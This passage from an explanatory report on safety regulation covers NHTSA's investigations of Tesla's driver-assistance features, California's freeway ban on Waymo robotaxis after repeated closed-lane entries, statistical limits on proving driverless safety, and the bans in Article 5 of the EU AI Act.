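| Type of crash | Reported up to August 2023 | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip or left a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes barely changed, but this is poor evidence of whether the remedy worked, because preventing half the crashes in each category would also have left the mix unchanged, and 20 crashes are too few to reveal a small shift. It would be more useful to know how far the remedied cars had driven. The remedy halved the crash rate if cars with the old software would have had 40 such crashes over the same distance, but achieved nothing if they would have had 20. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy,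 and whether the company had ever predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, as having received the update by January 2026. That figure doesn't show whether Autopilot drivers now watch the road, though a similar figure for the rolling stop would be nearly enough to confirm that the feature was gone. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its query, so whether the remedy is adequate still seems to be officially undecided.

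### Updates without a recall

NHTSA sometimes accepts a software fix without a recall. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" lets an owner use a phone app to bring the car across a car park. The owner watches the car and can stop it. When NHTSA began investigating crashes involving the feature in January 2025, it planned to look at the car's top speed in this mode and whether a slow phone connection lengthened its stopping distance.

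NHTSA closed its case on Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature in April 2026. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among an estimated 2,585,000 cars. Nobody was hurt. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short posts and other parked vehicles, and in two crashes the software failed to detect that snow had covered the cameras. Tesla released six updates in 2025, which improved the detection of blocked cameras and moving gates.

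NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were few and low in severity. Owners had used the feature millions of times, and even at two million uses, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600. A performance standard relies on similar reasoning, but NHTSA never said in advance what rate would be acceptable. The agency also said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect. In July 2026 it gave a similar reason, a low demonstrated hazard, for ending an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

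A more serious case concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs when its cameras have a poor view. In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the view. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

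NHTSA had identified nine crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was used in poor visibility, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system warned of poor visibility immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

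Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA noted this statement in its companion document of the same title and date, but did not know when Tesla had sent the update to customers or which cars had it. The agency was still asking in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which set a deadline of 12 August. It also asked why Tesla changed a degraded-vision alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A company that fails to answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. No recall over the visibility problem appears to have followed.

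In much of the letter, NHTSA asks how often the detection software correctly spots a poor view, misses one or raises a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's cameras are blinded for 10 minutes in every 10,000. Software that flags 90% of those minutes and 1% of the rest would produce 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Drivers might soon ignore them all. If Tesla made the software less sensitive, it would give fewer false warnings but miss more of the real danger. Engineers can always adjust the sensitivity, so it isn't obvious when the work of improving the warnings is finished.

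NHTSA could ask Tesla to disable FSD in fog, but the car would then have to recognise fog, and the alleged defect is that it fails to recognise poor visibility. A requirement to fit radar would be easier to inspect, but it would be a design standard, and NHTSA would have to show that radar solves the problem at a reasonable cost. The agency seems interested in the question, since it has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

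### Why the removal was quick and the warnings were disputed

NHTSA and Tesla spent most of the Autopilot case establishing that there was a defect. This took years of investigation because the defect lay in how people behaved when the car did most of the driving. Tesla filed a recall eight weeks after the agency presented its findings. For the rolling stop, a description of the feature was enough to establish the defect. Tesla removed the feature quickly after meeting with NHTSA, but customers had already been using it for 15 months when they met.

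The rolling-stop remedy was also easier to check. An inspector could take a recalled car to a quiet all-way stop that met all the conditions under which the feature used to operate, and if the car rolled through, the remedy had failed. No single drive could show that the Autopilot remedy had worked, because an alert driver might have been alert without it. NHTSA would have to compare many drivers over many miles on similar roads, and Tesla holds most of the data.

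Tesla also had little reason to fight for the rolling stop, which saved its customers a few seconds at empty intersections. It had more reason to defend Autopilot, which was in nearly every car it had sold in the United States. The Safety Act lets the manufacturer choose the form of the remedy, at least initially, and a company will prefer one that leaves its product intact.

NHTSA objected that drivers could engage Autopilot away from highways, and Tesla responded by monitoring those drivers more strictly. Tesla could instead have restricted Autopilot to highways, a narrower change than removing it entirely. An inspector could have checked the restriction in an afternoon by driving with a map. It would have ended any Autopilot crashes on city streets but would not have addressed driver inattention on highways.

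Switching off Autopilot might also have led to deaths, as a ban on airbags would have. The closing summary of NHTSA's investigation reports the number of crashes with Autopilot engaged but does not estimate how many Autopilot prevented. If Autopilot brakes for hazards that tired drivers miss, some of those drivers would have crashed without it, but NHTSA's findings do not show that its benefits are as large as those of airbags.

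### What the removal left unproved

Nobody showed that the rolling stop was dangerous. Tesla's report says only that it "may increase the risk of collision". The lack of known crashes doesn't show that it was safe either, because the report does not say how many rolling stops the cars made.

Even a million rolling stops without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below about three in a million, by the same arithmetic as for the delivery robots. If full stops at similar intersections lead to one crash in ten million, rolling stops could still have been nearly 30 times as dangerous without anyone noticing. They could also have been safer. A defender might argue that the software looked in every direction at once, or that human drivers behind a Tesla expect it to roll and sometimes hit it when it stops. NHTSA could find out only through a large comparison, and the few seconds saved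 hardly justified the expense. That made removing the feature reasonable, but the removal is not evidence that the roads became safer.

It also provided no evidence about the rest of FSD. The same package later led to the 2023 recall and to the investigations of red lights and poor visibility. To judge the whole system, NHTSA would need reliable counts of crashes and of miles driven with the system on, and its records don't provide them. A 2021 NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report crashes involving these systems within one to five days, depending on severity. CBT News reports that Tesla filed many of its reports months late and blamed problems with data collection. In the visibility case, Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

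Tesla publishes comparisons in which FSD looks far safer than human drivers. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind them weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. The public has little to check Tesla's comparisons against. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal American crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn from such records. A system engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it, and without the miles driven on comparable roads, a count of fatal crashes cannot show whether the software drives better or worse than a person.

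## Can a driverless car be safer than people on average and still have a capability banned?

It can, as happened with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That same month, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction. Both the good record and the fault can be real, because a fault confined to one kind of road has little effect on an average across all roads.

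An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designs it for, which can include road types, areas, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Maps define part of Waymo's domain, and one on file with the CPUC, California's utilities commission, shows an enlarged area in Northern California that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. When California banned freeway driving, it removed one road type from that domain, although the cars are still capable of driving on freeways.

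### Seven months of closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

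Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June decided to recall the software in 3,871 cars. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep the cars away from such lanes, but on 9 November three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

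| Entries into closed freeway lanes | What Waymo did next | Next known entries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 on 11 and 19 April | Restricted freeway driving, improved its handling of closures | 7 on 18 May |
| 7 on 18 May | Restricted freeway driving, recalled and replaced the software | 8 from 1 October to 6 November |
| 8 from 1 October to 6 November | Updated the software on 6 November | 3 on 9 November |

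*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, which could be a separate incident or the one that Waymo dates to the 9th. Around the same time, another Waymo came up behind highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

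The DMV imposed the freeway ban on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere else too. It had offered freeway rides only in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

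On 19 November Waymo filed two federal recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and that Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other recall concerned the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only fix was to keep the cars off freeways.

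Waymo had handled floods in much the same way. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected deep water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as an interim remedy for 3,791 cars while the company worked on a final one.

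These restrictions work because they depend on something the company knows reliably. A Waymo may misread a row of cones, but it can use its map to determine whether the road ahead is a freeway. A fog restriction is harder to apply, as Tesla's case showed, because the car has to detect the fog first. The freeway restriction is also broader than the problem, since it now keeps Waymo's cars off all freeways, although most freeway miles have no construction.

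### How California took away one road type

The DMV could ban a single capability because regulations that California approved in April 2026 let it impose limits narrower than taking away a permit. Before then, Waymo's former rival Cruise had lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

A company must still qualify for the permit. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Finally, it must state the operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

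The DMV must then be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define "unreasonable" numerically. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepts that "no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems" and asks companies to explain which standards and methods they used. So California's regime is mainly management-based, with the addition of a loosely worded performance standard.

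California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulations, sets out what the department can do if a problem doesn't justify suspending the whole permit. The DMV can shrink the fleet, cut the hours of operation, require a person in the car, or reduce the operational design domain by area, road type or weather. Normally the company gets 30 days' notice, but the DMV can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", the phrase it used about Waymo. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

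The company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The freeway ban is not a feature-level ban in the strict sense, because good evidence can end it. Waymo again bears the burden of proof for freeway driving, roughly as a drug company does before approval.

An open federal recall of a company's driving software is enough for the DMV to immediately restrict or suspend the affected cars. This could discourage companies from reporting defects promptly, although federal law requires them to report. Waymo filed its recall eight days after the ban, when it had less to lose.

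The rules also allow a much narrower ban. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes of the message. A similar system for road works would inconvenience riders far less than barring driverless cars from every freeway. But it would only work if contractors announced each closure accurately and on time, and the cars then stayed out. In April, six cars drove into freeway closures in Phoenix that had been planned in advance.

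### Safer than which drivers?

Waymo's 82% figure depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, describe the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*.

Waymo's crash rate is the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA divided by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The human rate is based on police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the same places. It is weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a dense downtown has more crashes per mile than a suburb. It is then raised to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

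The adjustment for unreported crashes matters. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. If they missed none, the human rate would be only 68% of the adjusted one, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower.

Critics have a stronger point when they object that the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The right comparison depends on the question. A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis wants to know who would otherwise be driving, and some of those people would be tired or drunk. An engineer deciding whether the software drives well might prefer to compare it with the sober driver.

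Waymo also analyses its own record. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re is a partial check, because it used liability claims instead of police reports. It found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human-driven cars would have produced. Claims leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault, so the two methods measure different things, and it is reassuring that both suggest Waymo's cars are safer.

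The 82% figure is much weaker evidence about Waymo at 65 mph than about Waymo in cities, where it is good evidence. This is the biggest gap when applying the figure to the freeway ban. The 2025 benchmark covered surface streets because Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides to the public. Even if later versions include freeways, most of the accumulated mileage comes from city streets, where cars go slower and there are more pedestrians and junctions.

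### What 270 million miles can show

Deaths are a harder test than injuries because they are so rare. Suppose that deaths occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company has to drive far enough that a rate of r would have produced a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

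n = −ln(0.05) / r, or about 3 / r.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this to American roads. The death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

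Waymo's much larger fleet has now driven roughly that distance, but one of its cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count the death because the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's death rate may well be below the national one, but the mileage through June 2026 is too low to show this at 95% confidence.

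Injury crashes are common enough to support a firmer conclusion. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82% reduction would leave 180. Chance might move that figure up or down by about 26, which would put the true reduction between 79% and 85%. The doubts about Waymo's injury record are about the human benchmark it is compared with, so more miles will not settle them.

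The formula also shows that a short test can prove little about rare events. California's 50,000 miles for each phase of testing is 1/5,500 of Kalra and Paddock's distance, so the DMV has good reason to ask for a safety case as well. The formula assumes a constant rate, but Waymo replaced its freeway software in June and updated it again in November, so a large part of its record comes from software that its cars no longer run.

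### Who bears the risk

Even a perfectly measured average can hide increased harm to one group, as with the early airbags. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 1,000 people over some distance, including 10 road workers. Robotaxis covering the same distance injure 180 people, including 30 road workers. Total injuries are 82% lower with robotaxis, but injuries to road workers have tripled.

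Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Tesla's Autopilot remedy, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that better overall safety does not justify shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Road workers are a clear case because they get none of the benefit of a robotaxi ride and stand on a freeway with only cones between them and the traffic.

There is no proof that Waymo's cars have made road work more dangerous. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn entries. But even if the entries were independent, eleven without a crash would be consistent with a crash risk as high as 24% per entry. Several happened together, so they probably weren't independent, which makes the record weaker evidence of safety.

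The clustering of these mistakes is worrying in itself. When one person misreads a set of cones, the next driver usually doesn't, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that confuses one may confuse every Waymo that passes. Five cars made the mistake on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November.

A fair comparison would also include how often people drive into closed lanes. Waymo's July recall report does not give that figure. In an earlier case, Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations between September and November 2025, and no collisions. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers make the same mistake and still decided to recall the cars. So even the company did not treat doing better than the average driver as enough to excuse a specific fault.

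### Standards for driving as a whole

Other governments have tried to define how well an automated car must drive overall. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be.

A careful and competent driver is better than the average one. British courts already apply this standard to people, who are guilty of careless driving when their driving falls below what a competent and careful driver would do. A court can apply the test to a single manoeuvre, such as steering between cones into a closed lane, without considering the driver's record over the previous million miles. Under the British approach, a car could therefore do well on average and still fail the test.

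The Act also leaves a lot undecided. To pass its self-driving test, a car must travel with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", and somebody still has to decide how low that is. The government began gathering evidence for the safety principles in June 2025, when it said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries but not in the United States, has gone further towards numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. It specifies when the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front. If the closing speed is v metres per second, the system must avoid the crash whenever the time left before impact, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

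v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) slower, the system has to avoid a collision after any cut-in that leaves more than 1.18 seconds to impact, which testers can check on a track.

A formula like this is possible for cut-ins because they involve only a few measurable quantities, but no one has found an equivalent for driving in general. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering all kinds of automated driving, with a vote planned for June. It relies largely on a safety case, tests, reports from road use and audits of the manufacturer's safety management. UN regulations take at least six months to come into force after governments receive them, so this one is not yet binding even if the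 vote went ahead in June.

### Was the freeway ban worth it?

The best argument for the ban is that Waymo had tried and failed three times to fix the problem, so a regulator had little reason to trust a fourth prediction that a fix would work. The DMV also let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest, and most of its service areas had never had freeway rides. The ban was easy to obey and to check, since anyone who saw a driverless Waymo on a California freeway would know it was a violation.

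The argument against banning robotaxis from freeways is that riders still have to travel. Some will take a slower Waymo on city streets, which are generally more dangerous per mile than freeways. Others will drive themselves or call a human driver. If Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways, some of those people will be hurt in crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided, and nobody will connect their injuries to the DMV's decision.

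Suppose Waymo would have driven 50 million freeway miles in a year, and that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on those roads. (Both numbers are invented.) If people drive those miles instead, they will have 50 injury crashes. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower, it would have had 9. On these assumptions, the ban would result in 41 more injury crashes a year.

On the other side, eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year. The table shows how many crashes in closed lanes a ban would prevent, and how much worse each would have to be than an ordinary injury crash for the ban to break even.

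| Chance that an entry ends in a crash | Crashes prevented per year | Severity needed, if Waymo is 82% better on freeways | Severity needed, if Waymo is 40% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24 | 1.7 times | 0.8 times |
| 5% | 5 | 8.2 times | 4 times |
| 1% | 1 | 41 times | 20 times |

A car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could easily do several times the harm of an ordinary injury crash, so the ban looks sensible in the top row and doubtful in the bottom one. A regulator can't tell from eleven entries which row is right. That uncertainty supports a short ban much better than a long one, because riders lose more with every month of the ban, while the missing evidence can be collected.

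A narrower ban might have been nearly as effective. The DMV's rules allow it to restrict hours, and road crews do much of their freeway work at night, so an overnight ban might have removed most of the danger and kept the daytime rides. The department could also have allowed freeway trips with a test driver in the car. Waymo can apparently still do its own testing that way, since the restriction applies to its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). If so, the company could still gather new evidence during the ban.

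Waymo can make its case for returning without driving 275 million miles, because the fault is specific enough to test in staged lane closures. If its cars met 300 varied closures and entered none of them, the company could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1% of similar closures. That result may not hold on real roads, where crews will set out cones in ways that nobody thought to test. The school-bus recall is a reason for caution. Waymo reported that its software fix had passed validation before it went out to the fleet in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations under review had happened after the cars received it.

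## What does the EU AI Act ban, and how far do the bans reach?

Only the EU's legislators can change the list of bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, so no company can get one lifted with evidence about performance. California, by contrast, must lift its freeway ban once Waymo's evidence satisfies the DMV. The EU Act became law in August 2024, and its eight original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of them ban the use of AI for a certain purpose or in a certain place, rather than the underlying capability. For example, Article 5 stops an employer from using software to read its staff's moods, but not from using the same software on its customers.

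### Eight prohibited practices

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each prohibition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table gives each prohibition in plain words, with an example of something just outside it.

| What Article 5 forbids | What it leaves alone |
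|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm | Exploitation unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality, then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did | Credit scoring that uses relevant data and treats people proportionately |
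| Predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | Predicting where crimes will happen |
| Building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Searching the internet for pictures of one particular suspect |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Inferring customers' emotions |
| Inferring individuals' race, politics, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from their bodies | Labelling a lawfully acquired set of photographs to check that it represents every ethnic group |
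| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searching recorded footage afterwards |

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists a ninth prohibition, which took effect in December 2026, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

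In terms of the delivery robot example, these are mostly bans on use. Seven of the eight also cover sale, but covering sale adds less than it seems to for products with many purposes. The Commission accepts that the maker of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions may not know where customers will use it. It expects the maker to forbid the banned use in its terms of use, and to act if it learns that a customer is breaking them.

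The ban on scraping comes closer to forbidding a function wherever it is used, since it applies to any organisation that collects faces indiscriminately for a recognition database. But the ban still depends on purpose, so a company may scrape the same faces to train a model that generates images of fictitious people, because nobody will use that model to recognise real people.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on harm rather than on where a system is used or for what purpose, so they resemble a loosely worded performance standard. To prove illegal manipulation, an authority must show that the system used a manipulative technique, that the technique distorted somebody's decision, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. The authority doesn't have to show that anyone intended the manipulation, since a chatbot can pick up such techniques in training.

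The Act as a whole also does not cover military and national security uses, research before a product goes on sale, or people using AI privately at home. Open-source developers are exempt from much of the Act, but not from Article 5.

### Emotion recognition, clause by clause

Article 5 forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system to infer a person's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators gave two main reasons in the Act's preamble. The software is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It is also intrusive, and workers and students are in a weak position to object. More accurate software would resolve the first problem but could worsen the second, because an employer would learn more about workers' moods. This helps explain why legislators banned these systems instead of setting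 a minimum accuracy.

The prohibition doesn't specify any kind of data, but the Commission limits it to biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. These include faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not the words a person writes. So it seems a company could transcribe its employees' calls and search the text for signs of frustration without breaching this ban, much as a developer forbidden to use racial data might use zip codes instead. Data-protection law could still stop the company.

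The definition of biometric data is open to dispute. Under EU data-protection law, data is biometric only if it can identify a particular person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission uses this broader definition. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a privacy think tank's critical reading of the ban, points to a passage in the Act's preamble that ties the term to data-protection law. If the Court of Justice adopted the narrower meaning, the ban might not cover software that analyses a face but cannot identify the person.

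The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so a vendor can't avoid the ban on inferring emotions by claiming to detect an angry "attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count, because they are physical states. The ban also doesn't cover observation without inference, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile but may not conclude that they are happy. Whether the ban covers intentions is less clear, because the prohibition mentions only emotions and the Commission includes intentions without explaining what they are. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that watches an employee's face in meetings for signs that they plan to resign.

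The ban on emotion recognition applies in workplaces and education. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. Education includes admissions and every level of schooling. A school may not require its pupils to use a language-learning app that reads emotions, though a person may choose to use one.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. A medical use has to be something like treatment with a certified medical device or help for an autistic employee. An employer may not screen its staff for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer could monitor the stress of people handling dangerous chemicals if there were no less intrusive way to protect them, but could not use the results to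 judge their work.

Three cases show how these conditions fit together.

| | Call-centre staff | The same centre's customers | A lorry driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software detects | Anger in the voice | Anger in the voice | Tiredness in the face |
| Is it biometric? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an emotion? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the target a worker or student? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Article 5 forbid it? | Yes | No | No |

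The EU AI Act bans a call centre from using AI to track its employees' moods. The Commission allows this for staff training, provided that the results don't reach the human resources department or affect anybody's promotion. The Act itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court might reject the one for training.

The call centre may track its customers' anger, perhaps to help staff with difficult calls. But customers and employees speak on the same line, so an inspector could not tell from the software alone whose mood a manager was monitoring. For cameras that monitor customers in a shop or bank, the Commission asks for safeguards and an assurance that no employees are being tracked. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this treatment superficial.

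Other laws may protect customers. In 2022, three years before the AI Act's ban began to apply, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data-protection law by using AI to recognise the emotions of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voices.

The fatigue monitor doesn't need the safety exception, because tiredness isn't an emotion. If the manufacturer updated the camera to report that the driver was angry, the camera would need the exception, and the haulage company would have to show that the feature was necessary to protect life or health.

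### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition covers only the use of these systems, so companies may still sell them. It applies when police, or someone acting for them, identify people at a distance, in real time and in a place open to the public. It also covers identification by other features, such as gait or voice. A passport gate is not banned because it only checks that a traveller matches their passport.

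Police may use live recognition for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They therefore could not use it to record who attends a demonstration.

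Even for these purposes, police may not use the technology unless their country has passed a law allowing it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they generally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority. Like San Francisco's rules for delivery robots, these rules could fairly be called either a ban or a permit scheme. How much they restrain police depends on the country, because each government chooses which of the three purposes to allow and whether regulators can fine public bodies. A police force that breaks the ban may therefore face no fine.

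### The high-risk rules and their missing standards

Systems that fall just outside a ban are usually in the Act's next category, "high-risk". This category includes emotion recognition outside work and education, along with software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. Providers may sell high-risk systems but must manage the risks and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. The duty to manage risks is a management-based rule, while the duty to be accurate is a performance standard with no numerical threshold.

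Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The standards were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by separate EU safety laws.

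In the amendment's preamble, legislators blame the delay in the standards but don't explain it. Part of the reason is probably that the standards are hard to write. A committee writing one for software that sorts job applications has to decide what a correct result is. It could be the applicant an experienced recruiter would have chosen, or the one who turns out to do the job well, though the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The committee also has to decide how many errors to accept and how far the error rate may differ between men and women. The wording must also work for exam marking.

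Legislators also blamed member states for being slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. The bans took effect without those authorities in place. A company can obey a ban by not selling or using something, but it has to know what "suitably accurate" means before it can make a product that meets that standard. The bans still needed some explanation, and the Commission published more than 130 pages of guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply.

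The postponement leaves a gap in the rules for systems that fall just outside each ban. The call centre must now tell customers that software is analysing their emotions, but the vendor has no duty under the Act to make the analysis accurate until December 2027. Even after that, a vendor that lawfully sold even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting this duty until it makes a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. The bans apply to older products too.

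### Enforcement up to December 2026

For their first 18 months, the bans applied without a working enforcement system. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirmed in May that the enforcement rules would not start until 2 August and that governments were still appointing their authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their main point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

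Enforcement began on schedule in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three enforcers. The Commission's AI Office covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions, and national authorities cover everything else. Anyone who suspects a breach can file a complaint.

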